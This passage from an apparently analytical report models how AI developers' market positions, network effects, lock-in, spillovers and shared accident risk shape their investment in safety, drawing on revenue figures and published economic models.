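Goldstein and Salib think the cost of training is a weak barrier. They put it at roughly $100 million for GPT-4 and cite speculation of about $1 billion for GPT-5, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, so a $100 million model would cost about $12.5 million two years later. Because the last improvements in performance require the most computing power, a developer can save a lot by settling for a model slightly worse than the best. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model,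 which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million in late 2024. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure excludes the research that made the training so cheap, but others can now use that research.

Their argument works better for training than for running a large AI business. Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year, which is more than twice the company's annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Much of that money will pay for answering customers' questions, which isn't a fixed cost in the usual sense. But Anthropic has to commit it before knowing how many customers it will have, and few new companies could sign such contracts.

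*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) predicted that control of resources such as computing power, private data, and safety and governance procedures would concentrate the market, and that established technology companies would confine newcomers to building applications. This hasn't happened to Anthropic, which builds leading models, although it rents much of its computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. High costs may keep the number of leading developers small without protecting the first of them.

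### How Anthropic caught up with OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. If an early lead in users were decisive, OpenAI's revenue should have stayed ahead. The table compares annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Goldstein and Salib cite The Information for OpenAI's March 2026 figure. The other figures come from Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

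| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | almost $7 billion (October) | $10 billion (as of June) |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | over $25 billion |
| August and September 2026 | over $65 billion | on track to exceed $40 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew from less than a fifth of OpenAI's to a comparable or larger amount in under two years. The size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain because the two companies count some sales through cloud providers differently.

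It did so mainly by selling to businesses, which provided about 80% of its revenue in October 2025. In the first half of 2026, customers spending at least $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. Programming was especially important. Küsters and Kullas cite a mid-2025 estimate that Claude had 42% of the market for AI code generation and OpenAI 21%, though the estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

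Anthropic may now have its own first-mover advantage. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900% in September 2026, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Lock-in could explain part of this increase, but so could better models and new uses for them.

ChatGPT's lead among consumers has lasted longer. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026. In July 2026 it earned $312 million from mobile users, while Claude earned $97 million, according to INDmoney, an investment platform. These figures exclude subscriptions bought elsewhere. Claude's mobile revenue had grown about thirteenfold since January, so ChatGPT's lead in mobile revenue was shrinking quickly.

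A company that was not the first to release a chatbot can still have the most useful installed base. Google, for example, can offer Gemini to people who already use Gmail and its other products. Küsters and Kullas cite web-traffic data suggesting that by late 2025 people were chatting with Gemini more than with ChatGPT, although the amount of chatting is weak evidence of how many users or how much revenue each has. In early 2024, they expected one or a few companies to take most of the market for foundation models. By January 2026, they described competition among several strong developers but thought it might not last.

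Anthropic's rise shows that OpenAI's hundreds of millions of consumers didn't give it a decisive advantage with business customers. It doesn't prove that network effects are absent, because businesses may want something different from what ChatGPT offers. In the worked duopoly example, strong differences in taste can protect a follower even when network effects are substantial.

### Which advantages last

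Of the advantages of an early start, a lead in model quality has lasted the least. OpenAI was well ahead with GPT-4 in 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had better models than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. AI-assisted research could make such leads last longer, but it would help whichever company has the best models at the time, not necessarily the one that started first.

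Habits, remembered context and systems built around one model look more durable, especially for consumers who have no strong reason to try something else. Long-term computing contracts and access to customers through other products should also last, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have them.

The network effect usually assumed in the worked duopoly, half the taste cost, is therefore probably stronger than that of today's chatbots. This assumption would be more realistic if many companies offered their services through only one assistant, or if AI agents came to learn their jobs mainly from their users.

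## How much the leader invests in safety

We can use the formulas for prices and market shares to solve the first stage, in which the two developers choose how much to invest in safety. Suppose they choose at the same time, without seeing each other's decision.

### The investment rule

A safety level of s costs a firm c·s²/2, so the next unit costs c·s. One more unit adds w to the product's appeal, after any loss of capability. The leader also has a head start in appeal that doesn't depend on safety and consists of its installed base, nb, and any lead in quality. If B stands for this head start, the leader's total advantage is

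A = B + w(s_L − s_F)

and its profit after paying for safety is

(3τ + A)²/(18τ) − c·s_L²/2

One more unit of safety raises A by w, which raises the leader's revenue by w(3τ + A)/(9τ). Since the leader's share of new users is (3τ + A)/(6τ), this gain equals two-thirds of w times that share. The leader keeps investing until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

s_L = (2/3)·w·share_L/c

The follower's rule is the same, with its own share in place of the leader's. If w is negative, neither firm invests anything.

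The larger firm invests more in safety because finding and fixing a flaw costs the same however many people use the product, but the firm earns more from the improvement when it has more users. For a similar reason, the firms in Tsoy's model invest more when their market is larger.

A head start therefore feeds on itself to some extent. It brings the leader more users, which leads it to invest more in safety, which attracts still more users. Putting the two investment rules into the formula for A gives

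A = B/(1 − 2w²/(9τc))

Let w = c = τ = 1 and let the head start be B = 0.7, for example from an installed base of 0.7 with a network effect of 1. Then A = 0.9, which again gives shares of 65% and 35%. The leader invests 0.433 in safety and the follower 0.233. After paying for safety, the leader earns 0.751 and the follower 0.218.

### Why the firms respond to only two-thirds of what users would pay

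If the leader adds 0.1 units of safety, the improvement is worth 0.1 to each of its users, or 0.065 in total. If the follower kept its price the same, the leader could raise its own price by 0.1, keep all its users and collect the full 0.065. But the follower, whose product now looks worse, cuts its price by 0.033, so the leader's revenue rises by only about 0.044, two-thirds of what the improvement is worth to its users.

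If the firms set safety and prices at the same time, neither could expect the other to change its price in response. Each would then invest w·share/c, the full amount that its users would pay for. The one-third shortfall arises entirely because prices change after safety levels are visible.

Cellini, Siciliani and Straume (2018) find a similar loss in a model of providers, such as hospitals and nurseries, that compete over a long period. When providers keep reacting to each other, quality is below the social optimum and lower than when each follows a plan fixed at the start. More competition still raises quality in their model.

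### Comparison with other benchmarks

The table compares the firms' choices with several benchmarks, using the same numbers. External harm H is the harm to outsiders, per user, that one more unit of safety would prevent. The value H = 1, which means outsiders gain as much from safety as users do, is assumed rather than estimated.

| Who chooses safety | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing firms | 0.433 | 0.233 |
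| Two firms that agree on safety but compete on price | 0.2 | 0 |
| One owner of both firms, who also sets prices | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| A planner who ignores outsiders, at the same market shares | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| A planner who counts outsiders, at the same market shares | 1.3 | 0.7 |

At fixed market shares, the socially optimal level of safety investment is (w + H)·share/c. The leader is safer than its rival but provides only a third of this level. Even if it responded to everything its users would pay for, it would provide only half the optimum, because nobody pays it to protect outsiders. If H were 3, the leader would provide only a sixth of the optimum. These figures assume that users perceive the full value of safety to themselves. If they overlook part of it, the optimum is higher.

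Holding market shares fixed simplifies the comparison, but a planner might also want to move users. With n = 1 and t = 2, the benefit of putting everyone on one network exactly offsets the loss from giving some people a product that suits them less. The leader's head start and the saving from paying for safety only once then make a single network better, so the planner would give everyone the leader's product and raise its safety to 2.

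The joint-profit benchmark gives opposite answers depending on what the firms coordinate. Compared with firms that agree on safety but still compete on price, firms that choose safety separately both over-invest. Their combined revenue is τ + A²/(9τ), which doesn't change if both raise safety by the same amount, so the extra spending only reduces their profits. In Tsoy's joint-profit benchmark, the firms likewise coordinate their investments but still compete for sales.

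A single owner who also sets the prices can charge users for the full value of safety because no rival can undercut those prices. Average investment is then 0.5, compared with 0.333 under competition. Competition can therefore produce more or less safety than would maximize the firms' joint profit, although in this example it always produces less than is best for society.

### Network effects shift safety towards the leader

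Because the firms' shares add up to one, adding the two investment rules together shows that the average of their safety levels is w/(3c), which does not depend on the network effect n or the installed base b. With a stronger network effect, a safer product attracts more users, but price competition is also fiercer, so each user pays less and the two effects cancel.

The network effect does change which firm invests. The next table keeps the taste cost at 2, the installed base at 0.7, and the firms equal in quality. Its last column weights each firm's safety by its share of new users.

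| Network effect n | Leader's share | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Average of the firms | Average across new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.333 | 0.336 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.333 | 0.363 |
| 1.2 | 74% | 0.495 | 0.172 | 0.333 | 0.412 |

As the network effect grows, the follower's product becomes less safe, but fewer people use it, and the average new user gets a safer product.

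If the head start is so large that the leader wins every user, its incentive to invest in safety is even stronger. With B = 2.5 and the other numbers as before, the leader invests 1, the full amount that its users would pay for. The follower already gives its product away, so it can't respond by cutting its price.

These results conflict with part of Bengio's argument. Firms in the worked duopoly invest less than society would want, but strong network effects don't lower their average investment. Bengio also suggests that markets with large first-mover advantages reward risk-taking, so risk-takers may become common among surviving firms. The worked duopoly can't test this because it contains no gambles that might ruin a firm.

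The constant average assumes that everyone buys one of the two products, both firms face the same costs, and users care equally about the safety of each product. It also assumes that safety costs money but doesn't delay a release, and that neither firm benefits from its rival's safety work. The result also depends on the cost formula. If the cost of each additional unit of safety rose with the square of the safety level, the average would fall slightly as the market became more concentrated, from 0.577 with equal shares to 0.571 with shares of 65% and 35%.

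The most doubtful assumption is that safety costs don't depend on the number of users. This may be true of research and testing before release, but a company that monitors every conversation pays more when it has more customers. If all safety costs were c·s²/2 per user, both firms would choose s = w/c. The leader would no longer be safer, and neither firm would provide less safety than its users would pay for. Real developers have both kinds of cost, so the advantage of size is probably smaller than in the example.

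### A published model of security and network size

The published model closest to combining these elements is about cybersecurity. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2024) also places two firms at the ends of a line, with users who benefit from a larger network. The firms first choose how many of their system's vulnerabilities to fix, then set prices, and then users choose a product. Only some users can observe security. The firms are identical at the start, so the model has no installed base or other head start.

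Hackers act last, and each decides whether to attack a firm by comparing the cost of an attack with the expected gain, which rises with the firm's number of customers and falls with its security. Security therefore deters some attacks and makes the rest less likely to succeed. If a firm fixes a share σ of its vulnerabilities, the expected number of successful attacks is proportional to its number of customers times (1 − σ)². A successful attack harms both the firm and its customers.

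De Cornière and Taylor find that firms that charge users always invest less in security than is socially optimal. Suppose that a breach costs the firm 1 and each customer 1, that the gain from hacking and the cost of security are also 1, and that half of all users can observe security. Under their formulas, the firms then fix 37% of vulnerabilities, while the optimum is 60%.

Neither the network effect nor the strength of users' tastes changes investment, as long as the products differ enough to keep the two firms symmetric. As in the worked duopoly, their effects on the number of users that security attracts and on the price those users pay cancel out.

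But firms have less incentive to invest in security than in ordinary quality. Because large firms attract hackers, informed users are wary of joining the larger network, which makes them less responsive to price cuts. Better security reduces this wariness, which intensifies price competition. It also lowers the expected cost of breaches per customer, which leads firms to charge less. In the numerical example, firms fix 40% of vulnerabilities when no users are informed and 33% when all users are.

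This result partly depends on everyone already having one of the products. De Cornière and Taylor also consider a version in which better security draws new customers into the market. If it draws in enough of them, investment rises with the share of informed users but remains too low.

They compare security with an ordinary improvement in quality, and their result for ordinary quality matches the worked duopoly. If all users notice quality, each firm provides two-thirds of the socially optimal amount, however strong the network effect. The worked duopoly treats safety as this kind of improvement. That is a reasonable way to describe a chatbot that gives less harmful advice, but a poor way to describe an AI agent that becomes a more tempting target for hackers as more people use it.

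Network effects do raise investment when the product is free and funded by advertising. A stronger network effect still makes users easier to attract, but it no longer reduces the revenue from each one. In the worked duopoly, if each user brought in 1 from advertising, raising n from 0 to 1 would double each firm's investment, from 0.25 to 0.5. The leader would invest no more than the follower, since both would earn the same from one more user. De Cornière and Taylor find that firms funded by advertising may even invest too much in security, because they use it to take users from each other.

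In one model, when products are very similar and users pay for them, one firm pulls ahead even though both start out equal. It invests more in safety, charges less and serves more users, but it suffers more breaches because its size attracts hackers. A leader can therefore spend more on safety without having a safer product. In the worked duopoly, by contrast, the leader is safer and charges more.

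*Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (Arce, 2019) describes another model of attackers, by Garcia, Sun and Shen. Hackers choose between two platforms, and the smaller platform, rather than the larger one, competes by offering more security at a lower price. But Garcia, Sun and Shen measure security as the chance that a hacker picks the other platform, so a small platform may count as secure partly because it is a less attractive target.

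The evidence from software markets is also mixed. De Cornière and Taylor cite one study that found security patches came faster where there was more competition, and another that found they came more slowly.

### When the leader chooses its safety first

A leader that can commit to its safety level before the follower decides has a further reason to invest. Higher safety from the leader leaves fewer users for the follower to win, so the follower profits less from investing in safety. With the usual parameter values, the follower cuts its safety by an eighth of a unit for each unit the leader adds, so the leader's relative safety rises by 1.125 units.

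The leader's investment rises from 0.433 to 0.496, and the follower's falls from 0.233 to 0.225. Average safety increases. The leader's profit rises by only about 0.2%, while the follower's falls by almost 7%. These results require that the leader can't reverse its decision. Once the follower had chosen, the leader would cut its investment back to 0.434 if it could, and a follower who expected this would have little reason to reduce its own. A published promise to test carefully would therefore have less effect than a large testing team or a contract with an outside evaluator, which are harder to reverse.

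Moving first does not raise investment in every published model of quality. In *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Choice With Endogenous Quality*, Prusa and Aoki find that both firms invest less when one chooses before the other. Their combined profit rises, while consumers and society as a whole are worse off. In the worked duopoly, by contrast, moving first raises the leader's investment and lowers combined profit.

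The difference comes from how users value quality. In models like Prusa and Aoki's, as in Shaked and Sutton's, customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and firms offer different levels of it to avoid a price war. If the higher-quality firm improves, its rival also improves, since it can do so without becoming too similar. A higher-quality firm that moves first therefore limits its own quality to keep its rival further behind and weaken price competition. An AI leader could have the same motive if, for example, banks would pay far more for safety than casual users would.

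*Strategic Choice of Quality When Quality is Costly* (Lehmann-Grube, 1997) shows that the firm with higher quality earns more in such a market, whether the firms choose at the same time or in sequence. This holds for any fixed cost of quality that rises at an increasing rate. The worked duopoly gives the same ranking even without a head start: the first mover chooses 0.382 and earns 0.445, while its rival chooses 0.327 and earns 0.428. In the main example, however, most of the leader's extra profit comes from its installed base, so a safer firm's higher profit doesn't prove that its investment in safety was profitable.

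It isn't clear that either firm would agree to move second. In the worked duopoly, the follower earns 0.203 if it moves second and 0.218 if both firms move together, so it would also rather decide early. Lambertini (1998) reaches the same conclusion for firms that can choose when to set quality in *Endogenous Timing and the Choice of Quality in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, and doubts that leader-first models describe market entry well. But *Endogenous Timing In Quality Choices And Price Competition* modifies a related model and finds that the firms always choose to move in sequence. A leader-first model is therefore most convincing when one AI developer had to make its safety decisions before its rival existed.

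### What can weaken the leader's incentive

A large user base encourages safety spending only if the leader earns more when those users get a safer product. Suppose half the users of each product have contracts that fix their provider and price. Improving safety brings in no extra money from them, so average investment falls by half, from 0.333 to 0.167, even though they would benefit from safety as much as anyone else.

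Captive users have a different effect if the leader can raise their price. Klemperer's *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995) describes the choice between a low price that wins new customers and a high price that exploits those who can't easily leave. Suppose the leader has captive users equal to 30% of the new ones, must charge everyone the same price, and still wants to win new customers. It raises its price from 1.3 to about 1.73, and its share of new users falls from 65% to 56%. But its safety investment rises to 0.576, because making the product more attractive to new users also lets it charge captive users more. The follower now has more users and also increases its investment, to 0.290.

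If the leader instead gives up on new customers, it gains from safety only if captive users would pay more for it or stop using the product without it. The leader has no reason to spend on safety for users who don't notice it. Lock-in can also let a firm reduce its safety later, because it discourages customers from changing suppliers when conditions change, as Farrell and Klemperer point out in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*. Firms compete hard for customers before locking them in, but a customer who chooses a careful developer has little protection if that developer later becomes careless.

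Lock-in needn't lead to poor quality. In *Two at the Top*, a model of repeated price competition with switching costs, initial competition for customers drives out low-quality firms. If switching costs differ enough between customers, two firms offer the highest quality and together serve more than half of the market. This supports optimism about lock-in only where customers can judge quality before they commit.

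Even without lock-in, the leader may respond to the wrong users. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, shows that prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway. A firm that sets one price for everyone responds to the customers closest to leaving, because they limit what it can charge.

In the worked duopoly, all users value safety equally, so this problem doesn't arise. Suppose instead that the leader's most loyal users would pay 1.5 for a unit of safety, while those who might switch would pay only 0.5. The leader then invests about 0.21, less than half as much as before, even if its users value safety at 1 on average. If the users who might switch were security-conscious businesses and the loyal ones cared little about safety, the leader could instead invest more than its own users would pay for.

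## How the follower responds to the leader's safety

In the worked duopoly example, the follower invests less in safety when the leader invests more, because a safer leader leaves it with fewer users. The cut is small, and it disappears or turns into an increase under several other plausible assumptions.

### Why the follower cuts back

The follower's investment rule is s_F = (2/3)·w·share_F/c. Its share is (3τ − A)/(6τ), and A = B + w(s_L − s_F), where B is the leader's head start. Solving these for s_F gives the follower's response function, its best safety level for each level the leader might choose:

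s_F = w(3τ − B − w·s_L)/(9τc − w²)

Each extra unit of safety from the leader therefore changes the follower's safety by

−w²/(9τc − w²)

With w = c = τ = 1 and B = 0.7, the response function is (2.3 − s_L)/8, which gives the earlier figure of an eighth.

If the leader raised its safety by 0.1 and the follower did nothing, the follower's share of new users would fall by 1.7 percentage points. Improvements to the follower's product would then reach fewer customers, so it cuts its safety by 0.011. This makes its product slightly less attractive, so it loses a few more users and cuts safety further, until the total cut is 0.0125.

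The two firms' safety investments are therefore strategic substitutes. The follower invests less than the leader, and it cuts its investment when the leader invests more. Average safety still rises, because the leader's increase is eight times the follower's cut.

A stronger network effect makes the follower cut its safety more, since each user it loses makes its product less attractive to others. With a taste cost of 2, the follower cuts its safety by one-seventeenth of the leader's increase when there is no network effect, by an eighth when the network effect n is 1, and by about a sixth when n is 1.2.

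The follower wouldn't respond to the leader's safety if safety costs rose in proportion to the number of users, or if the products were free and funded by advertising.

Reputation can widen the difference between firms over time. In the model in *Living Up to Expectations* (Cabral, 2016), firms with better reputations invest more in reputation, so differences between firms tend to last.

### When the leader's safety work helps the follower

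The calculation so far assumes that each firm keeps the full benefit of its own safety work. In practice, some of that benefit reaches rivals. In 2022, for example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published methods for training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and Tsoy counts this kind of training as one way any firm can make a model safer. A rival can also copy a developer's testing practices, or wait to see what goes wrong when the developer releases a product.

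Let σ now stand for the share of the leader's safety work that the follower gets for free. Only the remaining 1 − σ makes the leader's product more attractive than the follower's, so the leader's investment rule becomes

s_L = (2/3)·w·(1 − σ)·share_L/c

The follower's rule doesn't change. The leader therefore spends less than the follower whenever (1 − σ)·share_L is smaller than share_F. The table uses the same numbers as before and adds together the follower's own work and the work it receives for free.

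| Leakage σ | Leader's investment | Follower's own investment | Safety of the follower's product | Average safety across new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.363 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.320 | 0.326 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.275 | 0.373 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.124 |

When half of the leader's safety work leaks, the leader invests 0.196 and the follower invests 0.275. The leader still has 59% of new users, but it keeps only half of the advantage from that work. The follower has the safer product once leakage exceeds about 21%, and it invests more than the leader above about 34%.

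Leakage also changes how the follower responds. If the leader adds one unit of safety and half of it leaks, the follower cuts its own safety work by a sixteenth of a unit, but its product still ends up seven-sixteenths of a unit safer. Once the leader has done the work, sharing it makes the follower's users safer with little downside. But a leader that expects to share its work does less of it, and in this example the average user ends up with a less safe product.

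The leader has a financial reason to keep its methods secret, because leakage of one half lowers its profit from 0.751 to 0.670 and raises the follower's from 0.218 to 0.303. It may also prefer safety work that is harder to copy. For example, employing people to investigate misuse of its own product mostly helps the leader, whereas publishing a training method helps every rival.

The leader invests less than the follower only because leakage runs in one direction. If half of each firm's work reached the other, the leader would still invest more than the follower (0.208 versus 0.125), though both would invest about half as much as they do without leakage.

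### When a provider's safety work replaces its customers'

In the worked duopoly, free safety work from the leader doesn't make the follower's next unit of safety less useful. If it did, the follower would do less safety work of its own. Tsoy's model describes this kind of replacement, but between a language model provider and the firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots.

The provider invests first. Safety investment here means collecting data for safety training, and accidents become rarer as the amount of data grows, but each further data point helps less. The provider's data helps all the firms, but it suits each firm's task less well than data the firm collects itself. If the provider collects g data points, they are worth g^ρ of a firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each firm then collects

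k* = max(0, k_m − g^ρ)

Here k_m is the total at which collecting one more data point would cost a firm as much as the point would save in accident costs. Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 2,500 data points, they are worth 50 to each firm, so each firm collects another 50 itself. If the provider collects 10,000, they are worth 100, so the firms collect none.

The firms thus reduce their own work by exactly as much as the provider's work is worth to them. Total safety stays at k_m until the firms have nothing left to cut, then rises if the provider invests more. It never falls, because a firm has no reason to accept a lower total than it would have chosen alone.

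The provider may nevertheless invest too little, because it negotiates its fees after it has invested. With flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it receives half of what the firms gain. If ρ is 0.5 and the firms still do some safety work themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would collectively benefit from paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately, and the work that one firm pays for would help all the others.

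This doesn't necessarily make the final products less safe. As long as the firms fill the gap with their own data, total safety stays at k_m and the industry pays more for it than necessary. The products are less safe if it would have been better for the provider to collect enough data to bring the total above k_m.

As the earlier example with two firms showed, competition pushes safety among the firms that build on the model above the joint-profit level. With four firms whose products are equally similar, each firm's incentive to reduce accident costs is twice as strong as at the joint-profit level. But each firm also sells less, so its incentive is 23% weaker than that of a firm with only one competitor. More competition can therefore raise safety relative to the joint-profit level while lowering the actual amount of safety.

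In Tsoy's results, competing firms don't respond to each other's safety. This comes from an approximation that treats accident costs as small compared with profits. Without that approximation, the formulas imply that a firm with a safer rival sells less and has less reason to invest, as in the worked duopoly. The follower's response there is also tiny when safety adds little to a product's appeal. If w were 0.3 instead of 1, the follower would cut its safety by only about a hundredth of the leader's increase.

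Tsoy suggests that having several providers would lower their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. However, firms in this extension are matched with providers before the providers invest, so a provider can't attract customers by being safer. The extension therefore doesn't show how one leading developer would respond to another. The model also excludes catastrophic risks.

### When the follower faces a looser standard

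A new developer may be able to take more risks than an established one without damaging its reputation. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study how much this helps the new developer enter the market. They attribute the difference to two causes, that regulation often applies only to models trained with a lot of computing power and that the public is more likely to discover failures in a product that receives many queries.

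Their model represents AI training as linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to example answers. Every input has a most useful answer and a safest answer, which may differ, for example when a user asks for dangerous information. Each company labels some of its examples with useful answers and the rest with safe ones, and fits a single model to all of them. A larger share of safe labels makes the model safer but less useful.

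Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that a company suffers reputational damage if its model's answers are, on average, too far from the safest ones, and that this limit is stricter for the incumbent than for the entrant. They also assume that users choose whichever model performs better. They then calculate how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance while staying within its own limit.

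In the simplest case, the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit. Suppose the incumbent must give 20% of its examples safe labels. Unlimited data removes all errors caused by having too few examples, but the fitted model's answers are still only 80% of the way from the safest answer to the most useful one. Its average squared error in usefulness is therefore 0.2², or 4%, of the average squared difference between the two kinds of answer. The entrant labels everything with useful answers, so its error shrinks towards zero as it collects more data, and it overtakes the incumbent at some finite amount of data.

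A stricter limit for the incumbent makes entry much easier. If the incumbent had to give 30% of its examples safe labels, its error would be 9%. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an estimate that a language model's error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.34. With this exponent, the entrant would need only about one-eleventh as much data as before, if the constant of proportionality stays the same.

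When the incumbent has limited data, the amount of data the entrant needs scales as a power of the incumbent's dataset size. The exponent falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as the incumbent's dataset grows. At first, doubling the incumbent's data doubles what the entrant needs, because both mainly lack examples. In a fairly narrow middle range, doubling the incumbent's data raises the entrant's requirement by only 68%, because the incumbent has to keep its model from fitting the individual safe labels too closely, which slows its progress. Beyond this range, the tradeoff between usefulness and safety causes most of the incumbent's remaining error, and more data for the incumbent no longer raises the amount the entrant needs.

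If the entrant also faces a safety limit, it can still catch up with finite data as long as its limit is looser than the incumbent's. But it needs far more data as the limits converge. Halving the difference between the errors the two companies could reach with unlimited data multiplies the amount of data the entrant needs by about 8, or by about 15 when the difference is already small.

These results show how a looser standard helps a follower compete, but they assume that the standards differ, so they don't show that a follower would choose to be less safe under the same standard. In the closest case in the worked duopoly, the capability lost to safety outweighs the appeal it adds, so w is negative and each firm is only as safe as it has to be. If w is −0.5 and scrutiny holds the leader at a safety level of 1 and the follower at 0.2, the leader's advantage falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and its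 share of new users falls from 62% to 55%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues recognise that although greater scrutiny of dominant companies makes the market more competitive, smaller companies take advantage of their freedom to be less safe, which leads to "a race to the bottom for safety". The model does not settle whether such an entrant survives in the long run. If it attracted many users, it might come under the same scrutiny as the incumbent and lose the advantage that let it enter.

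The result also requires a conflict between usefulness and safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that if a single model could satisfy both goals perfectly, an incumbent with unlimited data could keep all its users despite facing greater scrutiny.

A version of the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Two later papers that model safety spending cite it but start from different foundations. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* extends an earlier model of bargaining between a general-purpose developer and a specialist. Tsoy studies the incentives of firms already in the market and notes that Jagadeesan and colleagues focus on barriers to entry. Neither model has both a looser standard for the entrant and an incumbent that chooses how safe to be.

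### When the follower matches or overtakes the leader

The follower has more reason to be safe if customers differ in how much they care about safety. Firms can then avoid a price war by offering different levels of safety, as in Shaked and Sutton's model of quality. If the leader chooses low safety, the follower can become the safer firm and sell to the customers who would pay most for safety.

If the leader is already the safer firm, the follower usually stays behind to avoid a price war, but moves its safety in the same direction as the leader's. For example, the follower's best choice is four-sevenths of the leader's level in a simple market where safety costs the follower nothing, customers can choose to buy nothing, and their willingness to pay for a unit of safety is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the leader doubles its safety from 7 to 14, the follower goes from 4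 to 8, a smaller increase. In the worked duopoly, the follower instead responds with a cut.

Some buyers may refuse any product that is clearly less safe than the leader's. With the worked duopoly's usual numbers, matching the leader's safety of 0.433 would reduce the follower's profit from 0.218 to 0.200. The follower would therefore match the leader if losing these buyers would reduce its profit by more than about 8%.

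But a demand for parity can weaken the leader's incentive. If the leader chooses first and knows that the follower will match any level of safety, extra safety no longer attracts users from the follower. The leader then has no reason to invest, and both products could end up less safe than if the follower could fall behind. Buyers avoid this problem if they insist on a fixed minimum instead of only comparing the two products.

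Insurers might set such a minimum by refusing to cover products that fall below it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers can provide independent quality assurance for AI products, and lists Munich Re and the startup Armilla AI among the companies offering this kind of insurance. It adds that it is too early to know how this will affect the care developers take.

### Accidents that hurt every developer

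An accident at one company can damage its competitors too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses the possibility of an "AI Three Mile Island". The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged public confidence in the whole nuclear industry. If a similar accident is possible in AI, the follower's future depends partly on how careful the leader is.

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analyse a similar problem in which two airlines each decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. Screening costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a bag it checked in itself. Each airline also has a 20% chance of receiving a bomb in a bag transferred from the other, if the other doesn't screen. Its own screening can't stop these transferred bombs.

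If the other airline screens, screening saves an airline 100 on average, which is worth the cost of 95. If the other airline doesn't screen, the saving is only 80, because there is a 20% chance that the airline would have suffered the loss anyway. So each airline does what it expects the other to do. There are two equilibria, one where both screen, at a total cost of 95 each, and one where neither does, at a total cost of 280 each.

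The airlines' investments are strategic complements because a second bomb does no further damage. If losses added up, screening would always save 100, and neither airline's decision would depend on the other's. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) apply the same reasoning to other events that can happen only once, including bankruptcy.

The incentive to invest can be much weaker when any one of many firms could cause the accident. Kunreuther and Heal compare the airlines with a computer network, where a hacker who gets into one machine can reach all the others. With the same probabilities and losses and all the other computers unprotected, protecting one computer saves 80 in a network of two, 41 in a network of five, and almost nothing in a very large network. An accident that discredited all AI developers would resemble the network case more than the airline case.

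When neither firm is investing in safety, a leader can sometimes get the other to invest by going first. In the example with two airlines, if one visibly commits to screening, the other gains by screening too. *Interdependent Security*, a more general 2004 paper by Heal and Kunreuther with the same main title, identifies the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest, and shows that this is also the cheapest group to win over.

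Not all shared risks work this way. Kunreuther and Heal point out that vaccination has the opposite effect, since a person surrounded by vaccinated people needs a vaccine less. Burglar alarms with a visible sign send thieves to other houses, which gives the neighbours more reason to buy alarms. If a leading AI developer becomes harder to hack and attackers turn to its rival, the rival likewise has more reason to improve its security.

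In the worked duopoly, shared risk has to be large before it changes the direction of the follower's response. Suppose that a serious accident at either firm would cost each of them future profits worth V, and that a second accident would do no further damage. Suppose also that each unit of safety lowers a firm's chance of causing such an accident by h. A safer leader then makes it more likely that the follower has a future worth protecting, but it still takes some of the follower's users. The follower responds with more safety only if

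V·h² > w²/(9τ)

If h is 0.1 and the other parameters keep their usual values, V must exceed 11, about 50 times the follower's current profit. This might be realistic for a young company whose value lies mostly in its expected growth. With a smaller V, both firms invest more than they would without the shared risk, but the follower still cuts back when the leader invests more.

Even without a catastrophe, firms can share a reputation if outsiders can't tell them apart. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models a group whose members meet new trading partners in each period. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat if they gain from it. Trading partners sometimes find out that a member has cheated before, but not always, so they also judge each member by the behaviour of the whole group.

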